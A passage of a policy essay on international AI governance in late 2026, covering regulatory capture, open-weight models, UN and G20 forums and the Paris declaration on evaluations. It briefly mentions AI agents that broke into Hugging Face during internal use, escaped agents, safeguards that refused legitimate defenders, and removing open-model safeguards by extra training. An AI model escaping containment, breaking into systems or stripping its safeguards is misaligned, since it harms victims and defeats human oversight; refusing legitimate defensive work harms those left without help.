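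Pakistan, an elected member of the Council, came closest to making this objection. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that if a few set the pace at the frontier while restrictions held others back, a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion", as Geo News puts it in *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He said decisions about the risks could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". Dar was describing a possible effect of the rules, and did not say that the companies had invented the danger or intended the exclusion. He was at least as worried about powerful governments.

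### What the companies stood to gain

In a report that ABC News carried on 27 September 2026, the Associated Press asked what Anthropic and OpenAI had to gain from their warnings. It suggested two answers: their political goals before the US midterm elections in November, and the money that they and their investors stood to make from planned share listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies could present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

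Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

Anthropic's reply is fairly convincing on one point, that a share listing in 2026 cannot explain a position the company took years earlier. The listing may still explain why the company repeated that position so loudly in September. OpenAI's pause shows that it was willing to accept some loss, but not that the rules it wants would be fair to others. Warnings that a company's own product could endanger humanity may also have alarmed some investors, even if they made the company look responsible to others.

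OpenAI's record gives a better reason for suspicion. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to soften parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. A year later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. A company can sincerely want regulation in general and still resist most of the rules that would restrict it. Governments would learn more about companies' positions from their comments on draft laws than from their speeches.

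### Open models and the states that rely on them

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Rules written with closed models in mind could accidentally exclude open ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, cut off criminals and withdraw a faulty version, but the developer of an open model cannot do any of this once people have copied the weights. A rule requiring developers to be able to recall every copy would therefore effectively ban open models.

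Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models, gave the Security Council an example of what defenders would lose if such models were banned. When his staff tried to use leading closed models to respond to the July break-in, they were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff turned instead to a version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*. Delangue also argued that open tools are better for privacy and far cheaper. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) presents his speech as a plea for open AI against proprietary restrictions.

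His example is persuasive evidence that safeguards can refuse too much, but closed developers could partly fix this by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. The example does not show that open models are safe, because the ability that helped Hugging Face study an attack could help someone else carry one out, and that person could remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training. Rules that exempted all open models would not cover this risk.

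A fair rule would test open and closed models in the same way but treat them differently afterwards. Testers can examine an open model without permission, which makes testing cheaper. If they find a dangerous ability, the developer has to decide what to do about it before publishing the weights, because no later correction will reach every copy. The rule would also have to protect people who adapt a model. A university that trains an open model to read Urdu medical notes, for example, cannot afford a full set of tests. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

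Many governments have a direct interest in the outcome. According to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company can download a model many times without using it. But if Western states adopted a common standard without Chinese developers, a health ministry in Africa might find that the Chinese model it relied on had no certificate. Insurers and foreign donors might then refuse to support the ministry's project, even though the standard was voluntary and nobody had found anything wrong with the model.

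Leaders at the UN that week mostly asked for a part in writing the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). South Africa's foreign minister wanted the same for Africa, and India's defended each nation's right to develop its own models. In the Council, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

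Nigeria's vice-president was more hostile to a focus on risk, and told the General Assembly that his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia". But most of these statements are compatible with common tests, since they are objections to a standard that a few companies and rich countries write for everybody else.

### Why motives do not settle the question

A company can gain from a rule that the world needs. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, publicly supported international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol the following year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. DuPont's interest was a good reason to examine the details of the treaty closely, but it had no bearing on whether the chemicals did harm, which scientists had established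 without DuPont's help.

Governments can check the case for AI rules by setting aside everything the companies say about the future. Some of the remaining evidence comes from victims, such as Hugging Face and Australia's government. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a news report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. Most were presumably minor, and the count combines very different events. But this evidence embarrasses the companies, so it is unlikely to be part of a plan to win favourable rules. It supports a duty to contain agents during tests and to report failures, but is much less relevant to whether developers should need a licence.

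Well-intended rules can also favour large companies, as Yoshua Bengio's proposal shows. Bengio has no frontier model to sell, and according to Xinhua he named concentration of power as one of three major threats in his briefing. Yet he asked for licences, the clearest example of what Stigler thought established firms want from government. Requiring applicants to show a long safety record would exclude new companies. They would have a fairer chance if licences depended on containment plans and test results, and if the licensing office had to decide within a fixed time.

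Companies can also capture a system that has no public rules. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. This arrangement strongly favours companies that fear tough regulation. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that labs' decisions have to serve the public interest. Anyone who rejects common rules because large companies might shape them has to explain why rules that those companies write and enforce alone would be less biased.

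### Safeguards against capture

Public funding would stop developers from choosing and paying their own testers. It need not be expensive. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million from a developer with revenue of $10 billion, as much as Congress set aside for the US testing institute in 2024. But a levy can make the testers depend on the industry in a new way. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and fees from all industries, including tobacco and medical devices, now cover nearly half of the agency's budget. A drug company cannot pick its reviewer, but the agency negotiates its performance goals with the drug industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. A levy for AI tests would be safer if the law fixed the rate and the industry had no part in setting the testers' targets.

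Open drafting would make it harder for a company to insert a threshold that suits it. The drafters would publish each version, say who had proposed each change, and explain why they had accepted or rejected it. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research, which would put an accountable official in charge of the process. Testers would still have to keep some tasks secret, and people who do not work for any developer should write those tasks.

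Consultation alone tends to favour those who can afford to take part. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations contributed to the EU's Code of Practice, but campaigners complained that the largest developers had better access to the drafters than everyone else. A small open-weight developer cannot spare a lawyer for months of meetings, and neither can most governments. States could pay for some of these developers and governments to attend, with a technical adviser who has no ties to the leading companies. This would answer Wagner's complaint better than publishing a draft online for public comment.

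Conflict-of-interest rules are necessary but can easily be too strict. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer. Banning everyone who has would leave governments with testers who could not tell a good test from a bad one. Tom Wheeler, who wrote the case against self-regulation, ran lobby groups for the American cable and wireless industries before he became head of the US communications regulator in 2013. Critics expected him to favour his old employers, but in 2015 he pushed through strict rules on internet providers that both industries fought.

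It would be more sensible to look at what an expert still stands to gain. A former employee who holds millions of dollars in a developer's shares has a stronger interest in its success than an academic whose university receives a small research grant from it. Experts could be required to sell such shares or stay out of decisions on thresholds that affect the company. A waiting period before testers could join a developer they had examined would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but governments would have to pay testers more in return.

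California's SB 53 shows how a size threshold can work. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding these duties by using a small subsidiary. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents to the state.

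Both figures have weaknesses. A capable model may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Revenue is a particularly bad measure for open models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn very little even if many people use it. The law's maximum fine is also only $1 million per violation. A company facing the $20 million testing duty in the example would save $19 million by ignoring it and paying one fine, so a low fine can also make a rule favour companies with money.

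A cheap screening test for every frontier developer would cover most of what a revenue threshold misses. The small developer in the example would pay $200,000 for the screening, and a public fund would pay for full tests if the screening found a dangerous ability. The developer would still have to wait for the results and fix any problems the testers found, but it would not have to sell itself to a larger rival to pay for the full tests.

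## Which forum should decide

A levy, a size threshold or an open drafting process has no effect until some group of governments adopts it. The United States objects to any new global structures for AI. Most other states that spoke at the UN in September 2026 want some form of cooperation but disagree about where it should happen. They tend to prefer forums where they have the most votes or a veto.

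### China's preference for the UN

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador wanted the UN to coordinate the writing of principles for AI. His successor, Fu Cong, told the Council in December 2024 that AI was "not a cake for a small group of people" and that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs it (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*). He also opposed "discriminatory barriers", which presumably include American export controls on chips.

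On 23 September 2026 Fu asked the Council for more solidarity and cooperation, equal weight for development and security, and AI that benefits humanity, according to 尚 and 谭. Equal weight would be hard to achieve in a testing standard. China would probably reject a standard that made it harder for poorer countries to use Chinese models, or one that Washington could cite to justify more export controls.

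The UN suits China, which has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. More than 140 states sponsored China's July 2024 resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. China also leads a Group of Friends at the UN on this subject. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, told the group in May that global AI governance had to keep pace with the times.

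But China has also worked outside the UN. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In September 2026, despite its objection to small groups, China agreed with the United States to set up a channel for AI incidents.

China's general position gives little indication of whether it would accept outside tests of its models. The government already requires developers to assess public chatbots and register them with the internet regulator, although these checks mostly cover content it forbids. Chinese officials therefore know how to make testing compulsory, but letting a foreign institute choose the tests would be a much bigger step.

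### Russia's demand for consensus

Russia questioned from the beginning whether the Council should deal with AI at all. In July 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said the subject needed a professional, scientific discussion that could take several years, and that specialised bodies had already started one.

By September 2026 Russia also had conditions for that discussion. According to 尚 and 谭, its representative told the Council that people had to keep control of what AI does, that each state should choose its own controls, and that dialogue had to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

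Consensus is the most important of these terms. If the General Assembly could act only by consensus, any state, including Russia, could block any text. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons already require consensus, which is why around 100 countries could not open treaty negotiations there in November 2026.

Requiring consensus makes practical sense when a rule needs the cooperation of the states it covers. If the United States rejected a testing standard, other governments would struggle to apply it to models that American companies kept inside the country. The argument is weaker for Russia, whose developers are well behind the frontier. A standard could work without Russia's consent, though Russian companies could still download open models and modify them.

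The requirement that dialogue be intergovernmental would also change who takes part. Three of the four briefers in September ran companies, and most of the people who know how to test a frontier model work or have worked for a developer. Diplomats could negotiate a standard without these experts, but would need their help to find out whether it worked.

Russia and the United States both want national authorities to decide. A text that set out common test methods and left each government to apply them would satisfy much of what they have publicly asked for, but neither has said it would accept one.

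### States without frontier developers

The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo and the prime minister of Barbados both said in September that their countries should help to write the rules. In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, belonged to none of them, while seven countries belonged to all.

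Excluding developing countries from writing a standard could make it worse as well as unfair. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* warns that frameworks written mainly in rich countries may not address other countries' needs, and that developing countries with weak cybersecurity may "import vulnerabilities faster than capabilities". A ministry with few security staff would be an easy target for an escaped AI agent, so its government needs reliable test results more than most.

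These states want access as well as representation, and no single forum provides both well. Kenya could get access through an agreement with Britain to share test results, without any influence over the tests. It would have as many votes as the United States in the General Assembly, but the Assembly has no models, testers or computing power to offer.

Pakistan puts representation first. It has an elected seat on the Security Council until the end of 2026, but 178 of the UN's 193 members have no vote there. In November its ambassador told the Council that states should address all issues about the development and use of emerging technologies in UN forums open to all states, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

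Singapore has gained influence through model testing. In the United Nations transcript of the 2025 debate, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, notes that his "tiny city state" is not a member of the Council. But Singapore's testing institute has taken part in all four joint testing exercises to date, so the country has probably affected how governments test models more than most Council members have. Few small countries can afford an institute of their own, though several could share one.

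### What the Council can impose

The Security Council can bind every UN member, including states that had no say in the decision. It did so on 28 April 2004 in resolution 1540, after finding that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatened international peace and security. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, such a finding allows the Council to use its Chapter VII powers, which include measures that all states must carry out.

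Resolution 1540 forbids states to help non-state groups obtain these weapons. Each state must also pass and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against such groups making or acquiring them, and must control related materials through accounting, physical protection and export checks. The Council gave states six months to send a first report to a new committee, but most missed the deadline.

The contents of Resolution 1540 were less controversial than the method. The Council normally responds to a particular country or conflict, and states create general, permanent duties by negotiating treaties that each of them can refuse to join. The resolution created such duties for every state, as a resolution on terrorism had done in 2001. The five permanent members had also worked on the draft among themselves for months before the elected members joined.

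India, then outside the Council, warned that lawmaking by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, then as now an elected member, argued that a body of 15 states was not representative enough to legislate for the rest. It also objected that five of them had both nuclear weapons and a veto. The drafters responded by clarifying that the resolution did not override existing treaties. China opposed language on intercepting shipments, and the drafters dropped it. Pakistan then voted in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously.

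The controversy has mostly faded. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate by ten years. In March 2026 China's ambassador told a briefing on the committee's work that non-proliferation was a global challenge and that states should respect each other's legitimate concerns, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026).

A resolution on frontier AI could use the same structure. The Council would find that uncontrolled models threaten peace, then require each state to make developers on its territory test their models and report incidents. Most states would have little to do, because they have no frontier developers. Making that finding could be difficult, however. The Center on International Cooperation notes that Council members have done little to work out when an AI risk would count as a threat to peace under Article 39.

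The comparison with Resolution 1540 is weakest on the veto. In 2004 the permanent members kept their own arsenals and imposed new duties mainly on laboratories, ports and customs offices around the world, so none of them had much to lose. A resolution on AI testing would put nearly all of its duties on companies in the United States and China, and either country could veto it.

Even if both abstained, a binding resolution alone would not produce a common test. The Council never defined "appropriate effective laws", and states' controls on weapons materials still vary widely. If it ordered "effective" evaluations of AI, one state could require 300 long attempts at a simulated attack on a power grid while another accepted a single short one, and both could claim to comply. The Council would have to refer to a standard that somebody else had written and kept up to date.

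### The routes compared

The possible routes differ in how many states they need and in what they can make anyone do.

| Route | Who must agree | Who can block it | Does it bind? | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Nine members, with no permanent member opposed | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Yes, on all states, if the Council chooses | Days after a shock, otherwise months |
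| Presidential statement | All 15 Council members | Any Council member | No | Weeks |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of states voting, or two-thirds on important questions | Enough states to deny that majority | No | Months |
| Global Dialogue | Nobody, because it does not adopt rules | Nobody | No | One meeting a year |
| G20 | In practice, all members | Any member willing to hold out | No | By the end of 2027 |
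| Coalition of willing states | Those that join | Nobody outside it | Only if members write a treaty or pass laws | Weeks for a declaration |
| Bilateral deal | Two governments | Either of them | Only if both want it to | Days to announce, months to put into practice |

The Council's speed depends on events. Resolution 1540 took seven months after President George W. Bush called for it, but the Council adopted its resolution on terrorism 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A disaster involving AI could change American policy just as quickly. Governments would then have no time to design tests, which is a reason to write a standard now even if there is no prospect of the Council adopting it.

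The General Assembly is slower, but the United States has no veto there. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of the UN's Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A resolution recommending common tests could pass in the same way. It would need two-thirds of the votes if the Assembly treated it as a recommendation on peace and security, but a similar majority would easily meet that threshold. The difficulty would come afterwards, because the resolution would not give testers access to developers' data centres.

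The Assembly has already recommended testing. In March 2024 it adopted, without a vote, a draft from Joe Biden's administration that encouraged states to develop compatible ways of evaluating and testing AI systems before anyone uses them. The text does not describe any test, but a diplomat could cite it to show that every government, including the American one, had once accepted the idea.

The Global Dialogue is the most inclusive forum after the Assembly but the least able to make decisions. It could still help with a standard, because states without a testing institute could use the 2027 meeting in New York to question those that have one, and ask why nobody has tested a model's safeguards in their languages.

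A presidential statement would be easy to draft if it only welcomed work on common tests. But the United States would have to accept wording on a subject it does not want the Council to manage. The wording would probably be no stronger than what the Assembly adopted in 2024.

### The text signed in Paris

The only new diplomatic text on evaluations since the September session came from a coalition of nine governments and nine companies, which signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text and lists the signatories.

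The declaration's signatories promise to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", supported by common technical standards and tools. The framework would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. The signatories also recognise that the international network of testing institutes can help make methods and results easier to compare.

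Its most useful promise, though modest, is that the signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and tools. The repository would help a government without its own institute and let outsiders see when two testers had reached different results for the same model.

The declaration is a promise to write a standard, but it specifies no tasks, level of effort, number of attempts or threshold, and sets no deadline for agreeing on them. Developers commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that gives testers little access today could argue that it already complies. On incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of a shared classification and of exploring whether a new mechanism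 would help.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth. The criticism is fair, because the declaration creates no inspector and no penalty. But in one more specific clause, developers commit to have ways of shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in internal use, so a company cannot easily claim that this promise applies only to released models.

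Working through a coalition, France obtained commitments from the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft without the agreement of the US government, which did not sign. France could not have done this through the UN. But the coalition has limits, since Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Three of them sit on the Security Council. Sierra Leone is the only African signatory, so the text does little to address complaints about having no part in writing the rules. More countries could join later, but they would be joining a framework that others had designed.

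Two of the signatories, Britain and Canada, had already made a smaller agreement. On 13 October they renewed a partnership on AI security, under which they will share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Such agreements are easy to reach because the two institutes already work together. They may give the Paris framework its first real test results.

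### The Council meeting in November

The Security Council returned to AI on 24 November, when Latvia convened a high-level open debate whose title translates as "Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change" (Rinkēvičs, *Valsts prezidenta Edgara Rinkēviča paziņojums Latvijas Republikas vārdā*, 2026). Latvia was holding the Council's presidency for the first time and had made new technologies a priority for the month, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026). Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, spoke at the debate.

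The meeting therefore dealt much more with AI in war than with the safety of frontier models. António Guterres warned that today's wars had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Pakistan's ambassador asked states never to use AI against the systems that control nuclear weapons. Geo News also reports that Guterres wanted direct communication channels between states to prevent miscalculation, and told the Council that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility.

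France tried to link the debate to its September session. Its ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, reminded members of that meeting and presented the Paris Call as a way to promote common norms, according to Kilani (2026), in *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle*. He also proposed that the Council's sanctions committees take emerging technologies into account. This is realistic, since the committees already exist and have experts. It would help the Council notice when an armed group uses AI, though it would not help anyone test a model.

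Published accounts of the debate mention no decision on common tests. The Council had now discussed AI in two prominent meetings within about two months. Between those meetings, a text on evaluations had appeared in another city.

On the day of the debate, Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reported that Guterres had asked countries to create a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year. The Assembly took nearly two years to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first Global Dialogue, which was only a forum for discussion. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to hold governments to the deadline.

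### Britain's plan for the G20

The date Guterres set falls within Britain's presidency of the G20. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of that presidency. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes his promise to work towards common global principles and standards that would provide the transparency and access governments need. Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham thinks governments should take the biggest decisions about AI rather than leave them to technology companies.

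The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States and China, so it covers nearly all frontier developers, and it is small enough to negotiate a text. It is less attractive to the states that asked for representation, because Pakistan and Barbados are not members and the Democratic Republic of Congo takes part only through the African Union. Britain can invite guests, but they cannot block a text.

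The proposal, now named the Manchester Compact, would call for people to be able to intervene in what AI systems do, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain has not yet persuaded the G20 to adopt a text. The independent checks could include a common evaluation standard, but the difficult part would be deciding who counts as independent. The United States might accept checks by CAISI but not by a foreign inspector, and China would probably want a Chinese institute to do them.

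Earlier agreements give some reason for optimism. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted principles on AI at the OECD, and less than three weeks later G20 ministers, including those of the United States, China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. The G20 could act quickly because the OECD had already written the text. In November 2023, Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which called for evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. The principles and the declaration were voluntary and very general, and a standard with thresholds would be much harder to agree on.

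Britain presents itself as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). China has some reason to doubt this. Britain is a close American ally, and at a Paris summit in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign a statement on AI that China signed. Britain's testing institute is its best argument, since few other governments could offer the G20 as much practical experience.

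Britain's domestic policy is less helpful. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. The government can reasonably fear that developers would keep their models out of Britain if it acted alone. But its institute tests frontier models only with the developers' consent, so Burnham would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that British law does not require.

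The G20 normally acts by consensus, so the American position matters almost as much there as in the Security Council. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico article, describes a four-principle plan that has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

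Britain could try to go ahead without one of them. In November 2025 the G20's leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg although the United States had boycotted the summit and objected to the text. The Enikos headline calls the British plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that a smaller group is at least possible. But Britain already belongs to such a group through the Paris declaration, and a second one missing the same states would add little.

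The United States would probably sign only a text that leaves enforcement to each country. The Paris declaration already refers to standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and American officials helped write the testing institutes' guide. A G20 text could endorse that guide and let each government decide how to apply it. China has had no part in writing the guide, so Britain would do well to invite a Chinese institute to a joint test before asking China to endorse the method. The test should use an open model, which requires no access to secret weights.
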